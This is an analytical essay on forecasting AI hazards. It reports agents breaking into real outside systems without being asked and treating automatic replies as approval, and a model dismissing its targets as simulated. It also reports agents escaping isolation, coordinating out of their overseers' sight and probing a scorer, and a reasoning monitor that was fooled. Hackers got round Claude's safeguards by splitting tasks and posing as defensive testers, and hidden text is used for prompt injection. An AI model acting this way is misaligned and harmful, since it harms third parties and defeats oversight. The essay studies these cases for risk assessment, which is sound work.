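A model's claim that its targets were simulated may be a weak excuse for attacking them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, and they advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

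Tests like these are also better at measuring known failures than at finding new ones. AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing a model's behaviour. But it said that a full assessment must also find failures no earlier model has shown, and that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

### Harmful software before AI

Someone could object that software has long done harm that nobody ordered. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, onto the early internet. It destroyed no files, but it copied itself onto the same machines so many times that they became too slow to use. By a common estimate, it reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet.

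In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital updated the software on most of its trading servers but missed one, where an obsolete function started running again. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system sent more than four million orders to the stock market while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million.

On this view, the agents of 2026 belong to a category with a record of nearly 40 years. Its standard controls include fixing known weaknesses, testing updates before installing them and having a quick way to shut a system down.

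Knight's software neither chose targets nor coordinated, but the worm did a little of both, so the usual reply that the earlier programs did neither is only partly true. The worm found the addresses of its next targets on the machines it had already entered, and when two copies met on one machine, one of them was supposed to shut down.

A better reply is that Morris had written all the worm's methods in advance. Programmers took a copy apart, found the few weaknesses it used and closed them, which stopped it from spreading. Nobody can list an agent's methods in this way, so closing the weakness it used last time does not prevent it from finding another. The agent in AISI's most serious case was working on an exercise in breaking into simulated networks, and it ended up inventing people to win a stranger's approval.

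Malicious programs have also coordinated on a much larger scale than the worm. Criminals have used botnets, which are networks of many thousands of infected computers, to overwhelm websites. These computers follow the criminals' plan, unlike the agents at OpenAI, which made their own.

### Unrequested intrusion

The objection is right that intrusion by software is old, but by the working test this path to harm does need a new capability. An agent has to work towards a goal for hours, notice that a third party's system might help, and find a way into it that the agent's developer never specified.

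A familiar control was missing in both Anthropic's incidents and AISI's runs, much as the check on the conversion was missing from Ariane 5. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if it had kept the test machines off the internet, as it had intended. AISI, by contrast, gave its agents internet access on purpose. Ordinary precautions did limit the harm in AISI's runs. The maintainer reviewed the code before accepting it, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

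The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify because OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents and they got out. But human intruders also defeat isolation, so this could be an old control that failed.

Isolation is also impossible for many agents in ordinary use. The accounts model has to reach the company's bank, so the company would rely partly on telling it what not to do. Anthropic tested how well that works by replaying the moment when Opus 4.7 found the real company:

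| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real and years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly only reading data |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Instructions worked well on Opus 4.7 but less well on other models. AISI rewrote GPT-6 Astra's instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, and the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. AISI also repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but according to The Indian Express, the rate of attacks did not fall. Anthropic got Mythos 5 to stop in its own experiments, but only when the model had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

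Asking for approval is another old control, and it works only if a person answers. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that the model sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A company that let software approve payments could have the same problem.

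Monitoring did better in most of Anthropic's checks. Its cyberattack classifiers, which it had switched off for the tests, would have blocked the three incidents disclosed in July. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

Unrequested intrusion is therefore more like the Osprey's roll than like deep stall. The path is new, but known precautions can interrupt it if people take them, so it is not clearly a new category of hazard under the working test.

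Anthropic and AISI seem to disagree about whether the agents' behaviour is new, but they were describing different things. Anthropic was classifying tendencies within its models, and it denies that the incidents represent "a new kind of misalignment" because it had already seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning. AISI used the phrase "possible, sustained, and new" for what agents did to real people in its runs. An old tendency can cause new events when the model becomes more capable. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer the less alarming description.

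Premise 4 is stronger on past records. Before the incidents came to light, AISI had found that every model it checked for cheating attempted it. In its security tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6% of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). METR had also documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, The Decoder reports. These findings gave good reason to expect more rule-breaking, but they are not an operating history because they lack a count of the hours that agents have spent on real work.

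### Coordination among agents

Coordination among agents is a stronger candidate for a new category of hazard. It requires agents that can explain what they have learned, understand one another's messages and divide up work.

At OpenAI, one agent became the main organiser. It took over the research of the agent that had started the message board, and it sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to this organiser. The agents also adopted rules for holding, vetoing and owning pieces of work.

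Some agents ended their runs early, risking failure on their own exercises, so that the others could learn how the scorer responded. METR concluded that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone.

Communication between agents undermines controls that treat each agent separately. An evaluator who reads one transcript may see only a failed exercise, when the agent has passed useful information to hundreds of others. A model that checks another's work is also less reliable if the two can communicate. For example, a company might have one agent prepare payments and another approve them, as it would with two clerks. Clerks can also collude, but each risks dismissal or prison if the other reports it.

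OpenAI had intended to keep agents from communicating, which is the obvious control, but this failed against agents that were looking for a way around it. Logging all traffic between agents and limiting how many share the same services might work better, but there is little evidence yet. By the working test, coordination between agents is probably a new category of hazard, at least until an existing control proves effective against it.

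The record of coordination between agents is also very short. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May 2026. AISI saw coordination on a smaller scale, when an agent publicly offered to work with others on the same exercise. Anthropic found no coordination in its four incidents. One large case and a few small ones show that coordination can happen, but they are far too few to estimate how often it does.

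Coordination also makes failures harder to count. Agents can pass a method to one another, which the 787's batteries could not do even if they shared a manufacturing fault. At OpenAI, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of agents were using it. A forecaster could record that as one incident or as 700, and the two counts would give very different base rates.

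## Persuasion and technical skill

People have known propaganda, hacking and biological weapons for generations, whereas before 2026 they had almost no experience of AI agents that organise themselves. When a model becomes better at persuasion, hacking or biology, a sceptic can say that the hazard is old and only its scale, its cost or the skill it requires has changed. If the sceptic is right, premise 4 is false for these capabilities, but the old base rates would still be unusable, because scale, cost and skill largely determine how often an old hazard leads to harm.

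### AI models against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of human and AI persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, and the researchers did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

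The table gives the average shift towards the position, compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Preparation and rewards | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | No preparation; £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead; £140 an hour and prizes of up to £1,000 | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations; prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 |
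| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research; prizes of up to £1,000 | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI models from four developers | Instructions to argue from facts and evidence | About 13 |

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters, and their checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across people and models, the number of such claims closely predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones.

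In the fourth experiment, canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. Their firm had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this influence faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. After four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The most anyone could give away was £1. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, whereas a voter at home can stop reading after the first paragraph.

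### What makes a model persuasive

Much of the same group had already studied which changes to a model make it more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's main training run predicted a gain of about 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect by 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

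Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after the main run, could matter more than size. The researchers compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they assumed were the same size. The newer version shifted opinions by 3.5 points more, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The change came with an update to an existing model, so a forecaster who watched only for new generations or larger models would have missed it.

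The researchers also made a small, freely available model more persuasive. They had it write at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A campaign can therefore build a persuasive model without using a large developer's product or being subject to that developer's safeguards.

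By the working test, persuasion by AI is an old hazard category. A skilled fraudster can appeal for a fake charity without a model, and at human speed the models did no better than skilled people. Controls such as charity registers and fraud laws still apply, although they are weaker against someone abroad. There is no record of large-scale AI persuasion outside experiments.

Without that record, the number of conversations is harder to estimate than the effect of each one, but the number probably matters more. A model shifted opinions less than twice as far as a canvasser did. If a campaign used a model to reach 1,000 times as many people, the total shift would be about 1,900 times as large, mostly because of the extra conversations. However, the campaign might struggle to find that many people willing to argue about policy for 14 minutes.

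Persuasion fits the old category less well when an AI system uses it on the people who are supposed to check that system, which Hackenburg and colleagues warn could happen. In the invoice example, a clerk approves large payments, and a model that argues better than the clerk might talk them into approving a bad one. A human colleague could do that too, but here the persuader is the machine that the clerk's approval was meant to control. Better persuasion could therefore weaken the control on other AI hazards, including some unrelated to politics or fundraising.

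### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Several AI developers have written policies that set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. An early version of OpenAI's policy tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025.

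The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has five criteria for tracking a capability:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests can measure the capability.
3. **Severe:** the capability could plausibly kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
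4. **Net new:** nobody could have brought about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of person behind it.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which criteria persuasion failed to meet. It added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

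The most likely reasons for OpenAI's decision are severity and speed. The experiments show that persuasion is measurable, and AI persuasion is arguably "net new" at its present scale and cost. But public opinion usually changes slowly, and it is difficult to attribute thousands of deaths to such a change. OpenAI could have dropped a new hazard for the same reasons, so its decision is only weak evidence that persuasion is an old one.

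Critics noticed the change at once (Fortune, 2025). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. By contrast, five months after the change, the rival developer Google DeepMind announced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in severe harm (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The EU's code of practice also specifies harmful manipulation as a risk. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal obligations, including those under the code, which covers harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026).

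"Net new" is much broader than a new hazard category. A scam that AI makes a hundred times cheaper would be net new, even though it causes harm in the same way and the same controls stop it. This definition is reasonable for a company deciding where to add safeguards, because a cheap scam can do more damage than an expensive one. But it would be too broad for premise 4, because almost any large improvement in a model would then count as a new hazard.

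### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ten days after OpenAI published the framework, it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Three days after the update, the company began restoring the previous version.

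OpenAI explained in more detail on 2 May that it had combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often like being agreed with, and the new reward weakened another that had kept flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among its release checks, and it went ahead with the release.

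AI researchers already knew this behaviour as sycophancy. A team led by researchers at Anthropic had documented it in five AI assistants in 2023. The path to harm required no new capability, and withdrawing the update, an existing control, interrupted it. This was therefore an old hazard with a new defect, which matches the pattern in premise 2 about aircraft.

The control worked quickly because OpenAI still had the old version and because anyone could see flattery in a single reply. Airlines, by contrast, had to wait more than three months for a redesigned battery before their 787s could fly again. A harm that builds up over months of conversation would be harder to control this way, because users and developers might not notice it until long after the release.

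The mission had also changed, even though ChatGPT still answered typed questions. OpenAI acknowledged that people were asking it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that the company had not made this use a priority. The change matters because flattery does more damage in a reply about stopping a medicine than in one about a poem.

### Emotional reliance on a chat model

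Some people who ask a chat model for personal advice come to depend on it. They may turn to it instead of friends, or trust its reassurance over a doctor's warning. Is this a new kind of hazard?

The case against calling this a new kind of hazard is that people formed attachments to much simpler programs. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that turned a user's statements into questions, somewhat like a therapist. His secretary knew it was only a program but asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. People also become dependent on therapists, partners and religious leaders, sometimes with terrible results.

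But ELIZA soon repeated itself. To become someone's main confidant, a program has to follow their life story and respond sensibly for months, which no program could do before modern language models. A human confidant can do this too, but has other demands on their time and may tell the person to see a doctor. The main controls on professional confidants, such as licences, supervision and rules about personal relationships with clients, do not apply to a chat model. Developers can add substitutes, such as reminders to take a break and referrals to crisis lines, but there is little public evidence of how well these work over long periods.

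In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that was over a million people. Unlike most records of AI incidents, the estimate has a denominator, but it is not a rate of harm, because it counts signs of attachment as OpenAI defines them, and some of those people may be better off for having something to talk to.

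Emotional reliance is probably a new category by the working test, because it depends on a capability that older software lacked and the controls on human carers do not cover it. However, it does not fit premise 3 neatly, because no single AI generation introduced it. It grew as models improved and more people brought their troubles to them, so comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor might never reveal it.

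Replacing a model can also distress people who are attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored paying customers' access to the old model. Replacing the 767 with the 787 is unlikely to distress many airline passengers in this way, even if they prefer the older aircraft.

### A simulated corporate network

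Hacking is easier to measure than emotional reliance, because an attack on a test network either reaches its goal or fails. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and became the first model to take over the whole network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

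Anyone counting only full takeovers would have seen nothing until Mythos Preview. The average number of steps gave an earlier warning. A simple calculation helps to explain why full success can then arrive suddenly. If a model gets past each step with probability q, independently of the others, it completes all 32 with probability

q^32.

A success rate of 30% requires q to be about 96.3%, and a rate of 60% requires about 98.4%. Cutting the chance of failure at each step from 3.7% to 1.6% therefore doubles the rate of full takeovers. Real steps are not equally hard, and one difficult step can hold a model back for a long time, but small gains in reliability still add up over a long task.

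Each version of Mythos Preview made only ten attempts, so the two may differ less in capability than the results suggest. If they were equally capable, the newer version would still get at least six of their nine combined successes nearly one time in five. AISI nevertheless concludes that large gains in capability do not always require the release of a new model, which is a useful lesson for anyone who studies turnover. A forecaster who starts a new record with each release may also have to start one between releases.

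The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring. The simulation therefore measures what a model can do when the usual controls are absent. To learn whether those controls still stop an attack, AISI would need to add them to the network and test the model against them.

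### An espionage campaign

A model can be useful to a hacker without completing every step of an attack. In November 2025, five months before Mythos Preview took over AISI's network, Anthropic reported a real espionage campaign that AI had largely carried out. Anthropic had discovered the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a small number of these organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. At the peak of the activity, Claude sent thousands of requests, often several a second.

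To get past Claude's safeguards, the hackers split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Claude sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secrets that were in fact public. Anthropic cited these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security experts questioned how autonomous the campaign had been and complained that Anthropic had not published enough technical detail for others to check. Anthropic had reasons both to play the episode down, because the hackers had used its product, and to play it up, because the report was also an advertisement for Claude's abilities. Even by Anthropic's account, the hackers mostly used standard tools, and the attacks were new in how little human work they took.

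The campaign falls into an old category of hazard. State hackers had been stealing data from companies and governments for decades without AI, and the usual defences work against attackers with or without it. Claude was doing what its users wanted, unlike the agents that broke into outside systems unasked. Using Claude even added a control, because Anthropic could see the hackers' requests and close their accounts, as it did. The supplier of an ordinary hacking tool usually cannot do that, and neither can the developer of a model that people run on their own computers.

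The old record is still a poor guide to the rate of such attacks. In the past, the number of organisations a group could attack depended heavily on how many skilled people it had. If a few people can now supervise attacks on 30 organisations at once, an estimate based on earlier campaigns will be too low, unless AI helps defenders as much as attackers.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each tracked capability. "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". This is close to the sceptic's distinction between more of an old danger and a new one. The table summarises the two levels for hacking and for biology and chemistry.

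| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful weaknesses | Finds and exploits unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks from only a general goal |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production process through connected equipment |

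A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. One at the Critical level needs them during development as well.

OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, about seven months after the first High model's release, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level.

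OpenAI's definition of the label suggests that Astra created a new hazard category, but the evidence OpenAI has published is mostly about finding and exploiting weaknesses. In tests led by experts, Astra discovered unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer. It also found several flaws in an operating system and used them to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

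These results are impressive, but human specialists have built such attacks for years, and some win prizes for them at public contests. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it satisfies either of the two conditions in the table. It satisfies the first by doing expert work without a person guiding each step, even if every attack follows a known pattern. The second, about novel attack strategies, is closer to the working test's definition of a new path, and OpenAI did not report a clear example of such a strategy.

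On the published evidence, attacks that people direct with Astra's help therefore still belong to an old category. Controls offer less reassurance here than they did for the espionage campaign, because nobody can fix a weakness before somebody finds it. Defenders therefore have to rely more on isolating systems from one another and detecting intruders early. The same skill can also reduce the number of weaknesses. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers. How often attacks occur will depend partly on who finds each flaw first and how quickly users install the fix.

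### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model can do hacking itself because the work takes place on computers. Making a biological weapon also requires laboratory work by hand, and good answers to written questions may not translate into that skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group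 a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. This difference could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

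So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the results of all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit or a small disadvantage, but makes a very large benefit unlikely for these models and users.

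The trial also left out parts of a real project. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of working on one virus from start to finish. Many made limited use of the models. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People with more practice might get more help from the same model.

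The trial's age is its most serious limitation for forecasters. It ran from June to August 2025, and most of its models were months old at the time. Participants received GPT-5 only in August and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Developers have since replaced these models several times, and the researchers warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for the most advanced models. The study took 39 laboratory sessions and about six months of analysis and writing, so even a well-run trial is likely to describe models that developers have already replaced.

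### Known and novel weapons

Like OpenAI, Anthropic sets different thresholds for known and novel weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The higher one covers models that could help expert teams with more resources, who might make novel weapons far more destructive than anything in the past. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold as the company then defined it. Opus 4 was also one of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, where it performed poorly. That result does not prove that Anthropic was wrong, because the trial could have missed a real effect and a precaution can be justified without proof of the danger.

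AI help with a known weapon is an old category of hazard. It mainly changes who can make the weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, killed people in Tokyo with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. Neither attack required AI. Restrictions on dangerous materials, screening of DNA orders, and existing vaccines and treatments can still prevent such attacks or limit their harm, though none of these defences is complete.

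However, the low number of past attacks is a weak guide to the future, partly because few people had both the skill and the wish to carry one out. Nobody designed that shortage of skill as a control, so losing it does not create a new category of hazard, but it did protect people. If a later model gave novices the skill that the models of 2025 apparently could not, attacks could become more frequent with the same weapons.

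AI help with a novel weapon could be a new category of hazard. The path to harm would depend on the new capability if even experts could not have designed the weapon without AI. Existing controls could also fail, because vaccines might not work against an unfamiliar pathogen and a DNA supplier might not recognise its sequence in an order. This conclusion is conditional, since there is no publicly documented case of anyone making such a weapon with AI. A trial like Hong and colleagues' cannot test it, because nobody could safely ask participants to make such a weapon.

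## What comes with the model and what comes with its use

A fraudster who hides a payment order in an invoice can succeed only if the model that reads the invoice is able to carry out the order and the company has given it access to the bank. The argument against using aviation's figures is based on model turnover, so it depends on the assumption that new hazards arrive with new models. New hazards could also arrive when a company changes a model's deployment setting, meaning the tools, permissions, instructions and users around it.

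The difference between hazards from a model and hazards from its use matters to forecasters because new models are easier to count than new uses. Developers announce their releases, but hardly any companies announce when they give an existing model new access, such as to staff email. Testers can separate the two kinds of hazard by putting one model in different settings, or different models in the same setting.

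### One model with two harnesses

The games in ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. An AI model plays through a harness, a program that shows it each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same set of games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets them carry forward only the notes they write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long.

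| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest reasoning effort than on the Standard harness at the highest, as TNW noted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

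OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains a similar gain for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

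The model matters at least as much as the harness. With the official Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which Astra scored with the adapter, so both the model and the harness changed. Replacing Sol with Astra on the Standard harness accounts for 55 points of that 92-point difference, and then moving Astra to the adapter accounts for the other 37. Changing the harness first would give the model a larger share, because Sol gained only 25 points from OpenAI's two settings, although that gain was measured on the public games.

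Any customer using OpenAI's API can turn on the same two settings, and so could make a model much more capable months after its release. A developer that tested for dangerous skills with a poor harness could miss skills that customers would later find.

The boundary between a model and its tools is not always clear. In another harness, ARC Prize gave Astra one tool, which let it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. A company's list of approved tools may therefore leave out some that its agent uses.

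### Orders hidden in text

Hidden instructions are the clearest case of a hazard that came from connecting models to something new. A language model receives its developer's rules, its user's request and any document it reads as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which parts have authority. This hardly matters to anyone else while only the user supplies text, but once the model reads web pages or email, strangers can also give it instructions by hiding them there.

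An early, harmless example came in September 2022, when people discovered that a Twitter bot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work would obey orders in those posts. The programmer Simon Willison named this kind of attack prompt injection. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not What You've Signed Up For* that it could be much more serious. They put instructions on a web page in type too small to see. When a user opened the page with Microsoft's Bing chatbot beside it, the chatbot read the instructions and tried to get personal information out of the user.

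By 2025 the same weakness had appeared in office software. The security firm Aim Security found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's internal data, even if the recipient never clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had suffered from it. That year Willison described the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. All three are part of the setting, so a company can reduce the danger by removing any one of them. The accounts model would be hard to protect this way, because it needs the invoices, the company's records and the bank.

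The hazard depends on the model's capabilities as well as its setting. GPT-2, a model from 2019, mostly continued whatever text it received and could not have carried out a payment order, whatever access it had. A hazard like this needs both capability and access, so it begins when the later of the two arrives. For hidden instructions, access usually came later, because models that followed instructions were already on sale when developers connected them to the web.

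The misconfigured tests of 2026 are a more disputed example. Anthropic blames the way the tests were set up, but MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that one critic, Tim Hua, thought the models had rationalised their actions. He urged the company to examine their internal states before deciding what they had believed. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to talk of rogue agents because investigations of OpenAI could help the company defend itself if they concentrate on the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions.

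Managers are responsible for a badly isolated test whichever model they test. But the model matters to a forecaster, because Mythos 5 attacked far more often than other models when Anthropic put them in the same situation.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have developed the fullest argument for focusing on the setting. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but deny that this must give AI systems dangerous amounts of power, because people can decide how much access a system gets. A company can give a system only the permissions its task requires, make its actions reversible, or add a circuit breaker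 that stops it when it crosses a limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to extend a system's power gradually. In one of their examples, somebody tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything more important.

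Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or for phishing, a fraud that tricks people into giving up passwords, because that depends on what the sender does with it. The main defences therefore have to be outside the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training. *At a glance*, a list of their most important essays, includes *AI safety is not a model property* from 2024, whose title summarises the point.

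"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay, argues that risks arise mainly from deployment, so the speed at which developers improve their methods is not directly relevant. If that is right, how often new models replace old ones is mostly the wrong thing to count. Deployment may be slower than the number of users suggests. The essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it.

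*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly but thought that its unforeseen abilities made it abnormally dangerous. The paper concedes that slow adoption does not protect anyone from attackers. A hacker, unlike a company, can use a new model at once, and the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

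They are fairly optimistic about software security, though they expect a difficult transition in which poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Automated tools have searched for software weaknesses on a superhuman scale for years, and defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems.

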